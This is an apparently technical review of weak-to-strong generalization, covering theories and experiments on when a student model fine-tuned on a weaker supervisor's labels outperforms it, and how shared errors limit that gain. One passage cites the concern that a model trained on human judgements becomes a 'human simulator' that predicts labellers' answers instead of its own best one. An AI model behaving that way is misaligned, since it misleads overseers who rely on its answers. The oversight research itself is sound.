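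To check the condition on the film reviews, Lang and colleagues used a paraphrasing model to generate neighbours. They blocked the words "incredible" and "horrible" so that the supervisor's rule would no longer apply, then had GPT-4 rewrite a sentence to include the word that gave the correct label. The measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, which gave bounds on the student's error of 5% and 37%. Each bound was within two points of the actual error. For negative reviews, the bound is below the supervisor's error rate, so the theory correctly predicted a gain. For positive reviews, it is above that rate, so the theory could not guarantee one.

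On reviews that contained neither word, or equal numbers of both, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, below the respective bounds of 37% and 33%. Coverage expansion therefore occurred for both classes, although correction occurred for only one.

The close match on labelled reviews is encouraging but not a full verification. The true expansion is the minimum over every student in the class. Finding it is computationally intractable, so the researchers trained several students on different samples and took the lowest value, which may be higher than the true minimum. Counting errors as in the example above, with a perfectly consistent student, also reproduces the published bounds of 5% and 37%, so these bounds seem to leave out any error from inconsistency between neighbours.

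In the later conference version of the paper, Lang and colleagues prove a result that matters more for full fine-tuning. If any function in the student's class matches the weak labels exactly, the expansion condition fails. A function that copies the weak labels is correct on every correctly labelled input. But if one of these inputs has a mislabelled neighbour, the function gives the two inputs different answers, so the correctly labelled input doesn't count as consistent. The remaining consistent inputs have no mislabelled neighbours, so c can't be positive.

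The neighbourhood theorem allows any function class in principle, but it gives no guarantee for a class that contains the supervisor. Enlarging the class without including the supervisor may reduce the expansion by making the supervisor's mistakes easier to fit, but it may also reduce the disagreement term in the bound.

One way to keep the theorem applicable is to count only the functions that training produces from some sample of weak labels, as the film-review check did. If full fine-tuning never produces a copy of the supervisor, the copy no longer rules out expansion. But the expansion condition then depends on fine-tuning's tendency to avoid such copies. The theorem would show how this tendency leads to a gain, but the tendency itself would still need explaining.

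The neighbourhoods may also work less well when the supervisor is a language model. A paraphrase can easily remove the word that misled a two-word rule, but a language model that misunderstands a medical question may give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase. The mislabelled inputs then have only mislabelled neighbours. Other neighbours, such as questions about the same fact, might still connect them to correct labels, but the student would have to treat those alike too. The film-review test used frozen features, so it doesn't show whether full fine-tuning preserves this consistency.

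### A proof that the student keeps its supervisor's bias

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about ordinary fine-tuning. They treat a pretrained language model as a mixture of "concepts", each a linear function of the input. A concept might be a persona, such as a pirate. The supervisor demonstrates the right concept but inaccurately, and the student has to learn an accurate version from these demonstrations.

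Somerstep and colleagues represent fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to the weak labels, with a pull of strength η towards the average of the pretrained concepts. The pull stands for the fact that real fine-tuning is brief and often changes only some of the weights. When the supervisor is biased, they prove that

student's error ≥ (1/(1 + η))² × supervisor's squared bias + (η/(1 + η))² × pretrained model's squared bias

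The full bound adds another term that is never negative. With no pull, η is zero and the student's error is at least the supervisor's squared bias, however many labels it is trained on. The copying argument applies again because the student can represent any linear function, including the supervisor's.

A pull toward the pretrained average can improve the student, but more data doesn't remove the remaining error. Suppose the true function has coefficients (1, 0, 0), and the pretrained model mixes it equally with another concept, (0, 1, 0), so the pretrained average is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Let the supervisor's coefficients be (0.8, 0, 0.6). If error is the squared distance from the true coefficients, the supervisor's error is 0.40 and the pretrained average's is 0.50. A student halfway between them has coefficients (0.65, 0.25, 0.3) and an error of about 0.28, which is lower than both because their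 errors partly cancel. However, no point on the line between them matches the true function.

The result depends on the supervisor being biased. If its labels instead contain independent random noise, a student with no pull averages the noise out and approaches the truth as the data grow, though it needs more labels than it would with correct supervision.

The paper's theorems don't contradict those of Lang and colleagues or Charikar and colleagues, although the paper contrasts its message with theirs. The misfit theorem also gives a gain of zero when the linear student is unrestricted and there is no pull. Lang and colleagues' expansion condition excludes students that can copy the supervisor, and it applies to separate classes rather than the continuous outputs in Somerstep and colleagues' model.

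Restricting the student changes the result. Somerstep and colleagues also consider a student that can choose only weighted averages of the pretrained concepts. In the example, these are the functions between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the one closest to the supervisor's function is (0.9, 0.1, 0). Its misfit is 0.38 and its error is 0.02, which add up to the supervisor's error of 0.40, as in the misfit theorem. The labels are the same as before, but the restricted class contains the true function and excludes the supervisor's.

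A developer can't impose this restriction directly, because the concepts inside a language model are not available as separate functions. Somerstep and colleagues propose showing the pretrained model some weakly labelled examples in its prompt, having it write new answers, and then fine-tuning on those. In one example, a weaker model called Falcon-7B answered in pirate style but named the wrong actor as the star of a film. GPT-3.5, given other pirate-style examples, kept the style and named the right actor. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 directly on Falcon's answers and asked it for rhymes for "instruct", it replied in pirate style but gave no rhymes, although it had answered the question easily before the fine-tuning.

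These are single illustrations, and writing in a persona differs from the classification tasks on which Burns and colleagues found widespread gains. Also, pretraining in the linear model affects fine-tuning only by pulling the student towards an average of concepts. The model has no features that could make the truth easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. A fully trainable language model may be able to express the supervisor's function, as the unrestricted linear student can, but still tend to stay near functions it learned in pretraining, as the restricted one does. How closely it stays depends partly on how much fine-tuning changes its internal features.

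## Do the model's representations stay fixed during fine-tuning?

In most theories of weak-to-strong generalization, fine-tuning doesn't change the student's internal features. Measurements on models from the GPT-4 family show that full fine-tuning does change them. It is less clear whether the change is large enough to undermine the theories, or whether it contributes much to the student's improvement over its weak supervisor.

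### What a frozen representation makes possible

A student with a frozen representation computes w · h(x), where h(x) is the list of features for an input x and w is a list of weights. With squared error, the training loss is a quadratic function of w, so every local minimum is a global minimum and a formula gives the best fit.

The best fit is also linear in the labels, which is useful for studying a supervisor that makes mistakes. Suppose the weak labels are T + e, where T is the true answer and e is the supervisor's error. The trained student is then the sum of two students, one trained on T alone and one trained on e alone. We can therefore analyze how the mistakes affect training separately from the correct part of the labels. With unlimited data, the student copies the part of e that its features can express and drops the rest. If the features can change, this separation no longer holds,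 because the mistakes also influence which features the student develops.

A fixed representation also lets us calculate the effect of random noise. If a linear model has k features and learns from n labels with independent noise of variance σ², the noise adds roughly σ²k/n to its error. With 50 features, 1,000 labels and a variance of 1, that is 0.05. Dong and colleagues build their theory on this kind of calculation, but replace k with the "intrinsic dimension", which is roughly the number of feature directions that fine-tuning effectively uses and can be far smaller than the number of weights. If the directions changed during training, there would be no fixed number to put into the formula.

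The misfit theorems of Charikar and colleagues and of Mulgund and Pabbaraju also rely on a fixed representation, at least in their main application, and so do the random-feature theories. Of these groups, Dong and colleagues argue most explicitly that their analysis carries over to full fine-tuning.

### When full fine-tuning is nearly linear

The argument relies on the kernel regime, in which full fine-tuning acts like training a linear probe on how sensitive the output is to each weight. The approximation holds as long as training barely changes those sensitivities.

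A network with two weights, u and v, shows when the linear approximation works. Its output is uvx, and both weights start at 1. The output's sensitivity to u is vx, and its sensitivity to v is ux. If training raises each weight by 0.1, the sensitivities grow by only 10% and the output becomes 1.21x, close to the approximation's 1.2x. If training raises each weight by 1, the sensitivities double and the output becomes 4x, while the approximation gives 3x. The approximation therefore suits tasks for which the pretrained model needs only a small correction.

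The most direct evidence for the kernel regime in language models comes from ordinary fine-tuning. In their 2023 paper *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested the kernel approximation on 14 language tasks. They found that it often described training well when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word, as in pretraining. But they used few training examples, correct labels and a model much smaller than GPT-4.

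It is hard to tell whether the models' representations stayed nearly fixed in the original weak-to-strong experiments. Burns and colleagues replaced each model's output layer with a two-output layer, initialized with the model's weights for the tokens "0" and "1". This start is closer to pretraining than random weights would be, but it doesn't ensure that the model's first answers are sensible. Fine-tuning may therefore have had to change the model substantially.

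### Fine-tuning on weak labels makes the truth easier to read

Burns and colleagues tested directly whether fine-tuning changes the model's final features. With correct labels, linear probes reached 72% accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 82%. When they first fully fine-tuned the model on weak labels, then trained a linear probe on its new features with correct labels, the probe reached an average accuracy of 78%.

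Fine-tuning changed the model's final features so that a linear function could predict the true answer better, even though the training used only weak labels. The probe would have scored 72% again if the features had stayed the same, but it closed 60% of the gap between probing and full fine-tuning.

Some of this improvement is expected. The fine-tuned student's output layer is a linear function of its final features, so a probe trained on enough correct labels should do about as well as the student or better. If the student is more accurate than a probe on the pretrained features, the probe's accuracy has to rise after fine-tuning. But the probe's 78% accuracy was also noticeably higher than the student's, so the student's features contained information about the true answer that its output layer wasn't using.

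A linear probe on the fine-tuned features can be perfect even when the student has copied every one of the supervisor's mistakes, so a better probe doesn't mean that fine-tuning favors the truth. Suppose the final features before fine-tuning are a and b, the true answer is the product ab, and the supervisor's labels are ab + a. No linear probe on a and b can compute the product. To copy the supervisor perfectly, the student has to develop a new feature for ab + a. If a is still among its features, a probe trained on correct labels can subtract it and recover ab exactly.

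In this example, the features have moved towards the truth only in that the truth has become easier to read from them. The result for GPT-4-family models might partly have the same explanation. Burns and colleagues compare it with a 2023 finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that the outputs of models fine-tuned on biased labels could be very biased while their features still represented the intended concept surprisingly well.

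Burns and colleagues suggest using this effect in two steps. A developer would first fine-tune the student on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then apply a weak-to-strong method designed for linear probes. The second step would need something better than plain probing on weak labels. In the example with ab, a plain probe would fit ab + a and reintroduce the mistake. The probe that reached 78% avoided this problem by using correct labels, which developers would not have for a task that people can't judge.

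The result also doesn't rule out the kernel regime. The final features depend on the weights of the earlier layers, so they can change even when the model is nearly linear in its weights. If θ is the change in those weights and J(x) contains the sensitivities of the final features, then after fine-tuning the features are approximately

h(x) + J(x)θ

The second term can add information that a probe couldn't read before, even if J(x) stays constant. The measurement therefore contradicts theories that assume the final features stay fixed, but it doesn't rule out Dong and colleagues' version, which assumes the sensitivities stay fixed. To test that version, researchers could train one student normally and another on the frozen sensitivities, using the same weak labels, and compare their answers on new inputs.

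### Does the change in features matter for the gain?

A student can improve on its supervisor without any change in its features. Burns and colleagues ran weak-to-strong experiments training only linear probes and found the same qualitative trends as with full fine-tuning, although full fine-tuning gave better results. A theory that assumes fixed features may therefore explain part of why students improve, even if it can't predict a fully fine-tuned student's accuracy.

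Methods that limit the change in features didn't help either. Burns and colleagues tried several ranks of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the change in each layer's weights to a low-rank matrix, and found no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. They also tried training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning all the layers from there, which Kumar and colleagues had proposed in 2022 to stop fine-tuning from destroying useful pretrained features. Neither this nor averaging the weights during training helped. Stronger weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to discourage overfitting, made no significant difference.

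If weak labels did most of their harm by damaging pretrained features, at least some of these methods should have helped. Their failure suggests that such damage was not the main obstacle in these experiments, but this is weak evidence because the experiments were preliminary and the researchers didn't tune each method carefully. Starting from a trained probe may also have had little room to help, since the output layer did not start from random weights.

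A low-rank change to the weights can still alter the features considerably, so LoRA doesn't test whether frozen features are enough. Burns and colleagues also report only that it didn't improve on full fine-tuning. If it did just as well, the gain didn't require large changes to the weights, but if it did worse, the student may have needed them. They add that limiting the student could matter more when it can fit the weak labels well, since their students were already bad at imitating the supervisor.

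### A student that learns its features from scratch

*From Linear to Nonlinear* studies a student that starts with no useful features and learns all of them from weak labels, which is the opposite extreme from a frozen representation.

Each input in the model consists of three patches in random order, like parts of an image. Two contain signals that depend on the label, and the third contains random noise that doesn't. A signal can be easy or hard, much as a dog's face is easier to recognise than its tail. For each label, the easy signal is a fixed vector μ, while the hard signal can be either ν or −ν. Some inputs contain only easy signals, some only hard ones, and some both.

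The supervisor is a linear convolutional network, which applies the same weights to each patch and adds up the results. It can't use the hard signal, because ν and −ν contribute opposite amounts to the score. Its accuracy on inputs with only hard signals is therefore 50%, however it is trained. If these inputs make up 10% of the data, its overall error is at least 5%. The paper proves that a supervisor trained on enough correct labels gets close to the lowest error possible for its architecture.

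The student has a layer of filters followed by ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. This lets it detect the hard signal with either sign, since

max(0, z) + max(0, −z) = |z|

The student can reach zero error with just two filters per label that respond oppositely to ν. It can learn these filters from inputs that contain both signals. The supervisor usually labels those inputs correctly because of the easy signal, so the hard signal appears alongside the correct label. The student can then use the hard signal to classify inputs where the supervisor's labels are only guesses. The theorems require inputs with both signals to be much more common than inputs with only the hard signal.

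When data are scarce relative to the strength of the signals, the student can fit all the weak labels, including the wrong ones, by memorising the noise in individual inputs. If it still has enough examples to learn the signals well, the memorised noise does little harm on new inputs and the student's error is near the optimum, a result known as benign overfitting. With fewer examples, memorisation dominates and the student does badly on new inputs. The paper derives the boundary between the two outcomes.

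A student can therefore fit every mistake in the training set and still have a large gain. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that a perfect copy of the supervisor has no gain, because a perfect copy matches the supervisor on every possible input, and this student matches it only on the training examples.

When data are abundant, the student learns the signals before it fits the supervisor's mistakes. It can reach almost zero error on new inputs while still disagreeing with a noticeable share of the weak labels in its training set. In the paper's experiments, training until the student fitted all of those labels left its error close to the supervisor's. This is probably because the supervisor's guesses on hard inputs are a fixed linear function of the noise patch, and a student that has to fit enough of them may learn this function instead of memorising each case.

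In this model, training changes the student's whole first layer and leaves the second layer fixed. This is the reverse of linear probing, and it is not full fine-tuning either. The student is not pretrained, and its filters start at small random values. The proof requires these values to be negligible compared with the changes that training makes. In the kernel regime, by contrast, training changes the starting weights only slightly.

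The theorem therefore shows that a gain can arise while the student is learning new features, even without a frozen representation. But the student's advantage comes from a nonlinearity that the supervisor lacks, whereas Burns and colleagues used supervisors and students with the same general architecture. The theoretical model also does not cover students that already have useful features from pretraining.

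### Pretraining as a good starting point

In the model of Yao and colleagues, the student computes f(w · x), where f is a fixed nonlinear function and w is the student's direction. The supervisor and the true task use the same function with different directions. Pretraining starts w near the true direction, v\*.

The inputs are normally distributed, with extra variance along a direction v that is related to the task but need not equal v\*. Pretraining estimates v from unlabelled inputs using principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance. The student starts from this estimate, which is a better starting point the closer v is to v\*.

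The student's starting direction matters in this model because f has no linear or quadratic trend, as with f(z) = z³ − 3z. A student whose direction is nearly uncorrelated with the true one therefore gets almost no information about how to correct it. With 200 input variables, a random direction typically has a correlation of only about 0.07 with the true one, and this shrinks as the number of variables grows.

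#### The guarantee near the truth

For a student that starts close enough to v\*, Yao and colleagues prove that

∇L(w) · (w − v\*) ≥ μ‖w − v\*‖² − φ‖w − v\*‖

Here L is the average loss on the weak labels, and ∇L is its gradient. Training moves w against the gradient, so if the left-hand side is positive, a small step brings the student closer to the truth. The constant μ measures how strongly the true task pulls the student towards v\*. The constant φ limits how far the supervisor's errors can change the gradient. (The paper calls the inequality "perturbed strong convexity", because without φ it resembles a property of strongly convex functions.)

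The right-hand side is positive as long as the student's distance from v\* is more than φ/μ. Until then, the pull of the true task is stronger than the supervisor's errors, and the student improves. Closer in, the errors may be stronger and the inequality no longer guarantees progress. In the theorem about the whole course of training, the bound on the student's average squared distance from the truth accordingly falls towards a plateau of

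2φ²/μ² + a term proportional to the step size

This bound can't show that the student beats a supervisor inside the region where the inequality holds. The supervisor fits its own labels perfectly, so ∇L is zero at its direction, and the inequality then implies that the supervisor's distance from the truth is at most φ/μ. The plateau is therefore at least twice the square of that distance. The student may do better than the bound, but the theorem guarantees a gain only over supervisors outside the region whose errors are still small enough to meet its other conditions.

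The region for which the paper can calculate a guarantee is also tiny. For three example functions f, it extends between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees from the true direction. Even at 6.1 degrees, the student's direction has a correlation of more than 0.99 with the true one, so pretraining would have to solve the task almost completely before the guarantee applied. Yao and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case figure. They mainly aim to show that the region doesn't shrink as the number of inputs grows, while a random start's correlation with the true direction does.

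They also report simulations in which the region seems to extend to about 50 degrees, but that figure comes from their choice of settings, not from measuring the region's edge. They set the correlation between v and v\* to 0.65, which corresponds to 49.5 degrees, and the simulated pretraining settled near that angle. They then measured the forces on the student there. When the signal in the unlabelled data was strong enough, μ was larger than φ, which they take as evidence that the student was inside a usable region. But the measured pull towards the truth was weaker than φ at every signal strength they tried (0.185 compared with 0.218 in the strongest case), so the supervisor's errors could have cancelled the pull if they had pointed directly against it.

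#### What the simulated students gained from fine-tuning

In another simulation, the supervisor's direction had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, and students started with correlations of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9. Yao and colleagues found that the students that started with high correlations ended up well ahead of the supervisor, while the one that started at 0.1 never overtook it. However, the students that started at 0.7 and 0.9 were already closer to the truth than the supervisor, so part of their advantage came from pretraining, not from the weak labels.

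A separate test of different learning rates gives better evidence that fine-tuning itself produced a gain. One student started further from the truth than the supervisor, with a pretraining direction whose correlation with the truth was 0.4. With a suitable learning rate, it still outperformed the supervisor.

An example shows how this can happen. Let the true direction be (1, 0, 0), the student's starting direction (0.4, 0.92, 0) and the supervisor's direction (0.5, 0, 0.87). The student's correlation with the truth starts at 0.4, and the supervisor's is 0.5. Halfway between them, the student's correlation is about 0.58, higher than either, because the pretrained student and the supervisor make different mistakes that partly cancel. If the student turns all the way to the supervisor's direction, its correlation falls to 0.5. In the longer simulations, the students' error did fall early and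 then slowly rise towards the supervisor's.

Fine-tuning changes every weight of this student, but the student has only one feature, and the function f never changes. A language model has many features that can change together, and fine-tuning might improve some while damaging others.

Yao and colleagues argue that pretraining is necessary for weak-to-strong generalization in large language models. They acknowledge that several theories, including *From Linear to Nonlinear*, show gains from random starting weights, and they see those results as complementary. The results differ largely because Yao and colleagues chose a function that a randomly initialised student can't learn from a realistic number of examples, even with correct labels, while the signals in *From Linear to Nonlinear* are strong enough for such a student to find.

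#### Checkpoints from real pretraining

To see when the gain appears in language models, Yao and colleagues tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of pretraining. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two openly available models with about seven billion weights each. Smaller models, such as the one-billion-weight versions of Pythia and OLMo, supplied the weak labels. The tasks were to predict which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or more harmless. Each student made one pass through 4,000 weakly labelled examples, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

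Students based on the earliest checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did not improve on their supervisor. Accuracy rose with further pretraining, then levelled off and fluctuated. The pattern was similar for both model families and both tasks.

The paper calls this a phase transition, which suggests that the gain appears abruptly, but it also says that performance in the main results "progressively improves" after the early checkpoints. The rise could reflect a threshold like the one in the theory, or features that steadily become more useful. Poor results at the start don't distinguish between these explanations, since a barely pretrained model does badly at most language tasks.

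The paper is also unclear about how much of each student the researchers trained. The main text describes a linear output layer on a "frozen backbone", which would make the students linear probes, but the appendix says the researchers "fine-tuned" the models and doesn't mention freezing. If the backbone was frozen, the experiment shows how pretrained features affect the gain, but it can't test the theory's account of fine-tuning, in which the student's feature turns towards the truth. Training the same checkpoints with frozen and trainable backbones would show whether full fine-tuning can produce a gain before pretraining has made the right features available to a probe.

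## Are the supervisor's errors independent of the student's?

To improve on its supervisor, a student has to copy correct labels more readily than wrong ones. Most theories explain this by assuming that the supervisor's errors are in some sense independent of the student. But different language models often make the same mistakes, so the assumption may fail in practice.

### How independent errors cancel out

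Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. The questions come in groups of 11 similar ones with the same correct answer, and the student gives the same answer to every question in a group. The student fits the weak labels best by giving each group its majority label.

If the supervisor's errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least six of the 11 labels are wrong. That happens in about 8% of groups, so the student is right about 92% of the time. With larger groups, its accuracy would approach 100%.

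Now suppose the labels are as accurate as before, but the errors fill whole groups, so that the supervisor gets every question right in 70% of groups and every question wrong in the other 30%. The majority label is right in 70% of groups, and the student gains nothing.

Real errors are probably a mixture of independent and systematic ones. If the supervisor gets 20% of groups entirely wrong and makes independent errors on one in eight of the remaining questions, its accuracy is still 70%. The student corrects nearly all of the independent errors and reaches almost 80%. Larger groups wouldn't raise it above 80%, because voting can't correct a group in which every label is wrong.

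Independent errors can also make the student worse on topics where the supervisor does worse than guessing. If the supervisor is right on 40% of the questions about a topic, the majority label is right in only about 25% of groups of 11 labels.

### What the theories assume

The simplest assumption is random label noise, where chance alone decides which labels are wrong. Dong and colleagues assume this noise is in the labels the supervisor learned from. The noise distorts the weights the supervisor puts on its features, and the student filters out the part of this distortion that the student's own features can't express.

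Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for this filtering. Their student finds the best squared-error fit to the weak labels among all linear functions of a fixed set of features. The supervisor's error then splits into a part that the student can express and a part that it can't, and

student's error = A + expressible part

gain = inexpressible part − A

Here A is the error that the student would have after training on correct labels.

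For example, let a, b and c be independent features with mean zero and variance one. The true answer is c, and the supervisor's function is c + 2a + b, so its average squared error is 4 + 1 = 5. A student with the features b and c learns c + b and has an error of 1. A student with a and c learns c + 2a and has an error of 4. A student with all three features copies the supervisor and also has an error of 5. The quantity A is zero in each case, because every student has the feature c.

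The same supervisor is therefore a good teacher for one student and useless for another. Li and Cai also show that, with several supervisors, the student's error depends on which errors the student can express, as well as on the size of the supervisors' errors and how far they overlap with each other.

Other linear theories reach similar conclusions. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that the gain grows as the supervisor's and student's features become less similar. In *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student suppresses the supervisor's noisy estimates in directions that its training barely reaches, but copies the supervisor's errors in the directions it does learn. The student also fails to learn any part of the true task that the supervisor's features miss, even if it could have learned that part from correct labels.

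The neighbourhood theory of Lang and colleagues requires only that wrongly labelled inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours. It doesn't require random errors or unshared features. The groups of 11 questions are a simple version of this, where errors meet the condition if they are scattered across the groups but not if they fill whole groups.

Full fine-tuning makes independence harder to define. A student with frozen features either can or can't express a given error, but one that can change its features may eventually learn almost any error. It then matters whether the student learns the errors more slowly than the true task, or needs more examples to learn them.

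### Why the misfit theorem doesn't need independence

The misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues holds for any pattern of supervisor errors, because convexity and realizability are enough to ensure that the student's disagreements with the supervisor, taken together, move the student towards the truth.

Independence still affects the size of the gain. In the example with features a, b and c, the three students have misfits of 4, 1 and 0, and their gains equal their misfits. An error that the student can express adds nothing to the misfit.

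### Experiments with simulated errors

Burns and colleagues tested how much the type of error matters by comparing weak labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. They first trained linear probes on SciQ, a dataset of science questions, using features from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family. Each supervisor used only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features, while the student used all of them. The student could therefore copy any supervisor exactly by giving the extra features zero weight.

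The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions and labelled another 13,000, with accuracies from about 58% to 85%. The students were not substantially more accurate than their supervisors. They agreed with them on many more test questions than the supervisors got right, so they must have copied many of the errors.

The researchers then took the correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as each supervisor's labels. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels. In a third version, the researchers added random noise to the labels of the 300-feature supervisor, which was about 80% accurate. The student trained on these noisier labels was only about as accurate as the original supervisor. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as in the example with mixed groups.

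Burns and colleagues compared more types of error with fine-tuned language models. Besides random flips and flips on the longest prompts, they tested flips on the shortest prompts, on the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident, and on the questions it answered correctly with the most confidence. PGR varied widely across these sets of labels, although all were equally accurate. The effect of the auxiliary confidence loss, an added training term that rewards the student for keeping its own confident predictions, also depended on the type of error.

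In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's errors trivial to copy by adding the weak supervisor's verdict to every prompt and asking what the student thought. The student could then match the weak labels by repeating the verdict, without doing the task. With ordinary fine-tuning, the average PGR was 0.2%, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it was 4.6%, compared with around 80%. Results with the confidence loss varied a lot between tasks, and several tasks still showed a clear gain.

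The weak labels in this test had the same errors as before, and only the student's ability to predict them had changed. Whether an error acts like noise therefore depends on the student as well as the supervisor. The test is much harsher than ordinary training, since a student normally has to work out how to predict its supervisor's labels.

### Do real supervisors and students make the same mistakes?

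The simulated errors show what happens when a student can easily learn its supervisor's mistakes. A student might also share its supervisor's mistakes before it sees any weak labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap and compared it with the improvement from weak-to-strong training.

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. To correct for this, Goel and colleagues developed a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

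CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer when each samples an answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. If two models are right on 70% and 80% of yes-or-no questions, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. If they actually agree on 81%, CAPA is (0.81 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.5. A CAPA of zero means their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance.

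The researchers paired four weak models (roughly one to three billion weights each) with three strong models (seven to nine billion). They trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. The less similar the supervisor and the untrained student were on a task, the more the student improved. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85.

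Much of this correlation comes from differences in accuracy. Goel and colleagues measured improvement from the student's own starting accuracy, not from the supervisor's. A student that starts out close to guessing has low similarity to its supervisor because their answers are nearly unrelated, and it can improve a lot just by catching up. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

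On average, training raised the students' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, while the supervisors scored 79.2%. The students therefore finished 3.3 points above their supervisors, which is less than half of their 7.4-point improvement.

The correlation has other limits as evidence about full fine-tuning. The researchers used LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, and trained with the confidence loss. They dropped three weaker supervisors because training on their labels made some students worse. Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between model pairs, so the 180 training runs are closer to 15 independent observations. The researchers also did not manipulate similarity, so some other property of the tasks could explain the correlation.

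Goel and colleagues also give more direct evidence that shared mistakes persist after training. They fine-tuned each strong model on correct labels to get a ceiling model, then sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model each answered correctly. The table gives the average accuracy of the student trained on the supervisor's labels for each type of question.

| | Ceiling model right | Ceiling model wrong |
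|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 97% | 42% |
| Supervisor wrong | 72% | 12% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on questions that the ceiling model got right, but only 12% on questions that the ceiling model also got wrong. Even that 12% may be chance, because training on a different random half of the data changes about 11% of a model's answers. However, the questions that both the supervisor and the ceiling model got wrong are probably harder, so the table doesn't separate the effect of shared errors from that of difficulty.

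The 42% shows that students also learned some correct answers from the supervisor on questions the ceiling model got wrong, so the strong ceiling is not a strict upper limit. The ceiling models averaged 86.3%, but either the ceiling model or the supervisor was right on 89.2% of questions.

### How often do language models share errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among the 71 models from one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models from the other, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

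Models from the same company or of similar size shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and size. Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare models of similar accuracy from different developers, and found the same trend among 130 models. They warn that if the trend continues, models will have less to gain from training on each other's labels.

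This evidence doesn't apply directly to weak-to-strong training, where the supervisor is much less capable than the student. Models of different sizes and accuracies tend to share fewer errors, and Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of a small supervisor's mistakes. The trend matters more if developers use highly capable models to supervise slightly better ones. The leaderboard models also date from 2025 or earlier.

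Shared errors limit the benefit of combining models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. A vote can also fall below the best model because the other voters are weaker, so the 87% agreement on wrong answers is clearer evidence of shared errors.

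*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Some of the correlation may be unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast is wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from other research, so the gap between people and models may partly reflect differences in the questions they were asked.

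A standard formula shows what such correlations mean for averaging. If N supervisors have errors of equal size, no average bias and a correlation of r between any two, averaging their answers leaves this share of the squared error:

r + (1 − r)/N

With ten supervisors, 79% of the error remains when the correlation is 0.77, and 28% remains when it is 0.2. Adding more supervisors never brings the remaining share below the correlation, r.

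### What if the supervisors are people?

Human errors may be easier for a strong model to imitate than a small language model's errors, because pretraining text is full of human opinions, arguments and mistakes. Christiano and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model trained on human judgements might learn to be a "human simulator", which predicts a person's answer instead of giving its own best one.

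Suppose people label 10,000 examples and get 90% of them right. A student that always answers correctly matches 9,000 labels, while one that always predicts what the labellers said matches all 10,000. Training on the labels therefore favours the second student, provided that predicting the labellers is about as easy to learn as the task itself.

Burns and colleagues argued that human errors would be easier to imitate, but they didn't measure this. Their supervisors were language models and, in a side experiment, an image classifier, and their simulated errors didn't come from people either. Adding the verdict to the prompt shows what happens when imitation is trivial, but not how close a pretrained model comes to that with real human labellers. Burns and colleagues suggest using children as supervisors for today's strongest models to check whether the results are similar.

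People may also have an advantage over models as supervisors. If people's errors are as weakly correlated as the forecasting figures suggest, combining labels from several people would cancel out many individual mistakes. The mistakes that most people share would remain, and those are probably the most common ones in pretraining text.

Comparing the labellers with each other can't reveal these shared mistakes. If every labeller overestimates a quantity by the same amount, their labels are the same as if the true value were higher and they were all right. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are all identical but the true answers differ, so the cases can't be distinguished with any amount of unlabelled data. Training on the first supervisor's labels reduces the squared error by 3 in one case and increases it by 1 in the other.

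A limited number of correct labels can be enough to choose among supervisors. In Li and Cai's linear setting, the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on how many features the student has. For tasks that people can't judge reliably, even a small set of correct labels may be hard to get.

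## What if training and test data are not drawn alike?

Most theorems about weak-to-strong training compare the student and its supervisor on inputs like those the student was trained on. In use, a model often receives inputs that are rarer, harder or newer than its training data. The student may do worse than its supervisor on these inputs, even if it does better on familiar ones.

### Where the proofs need it

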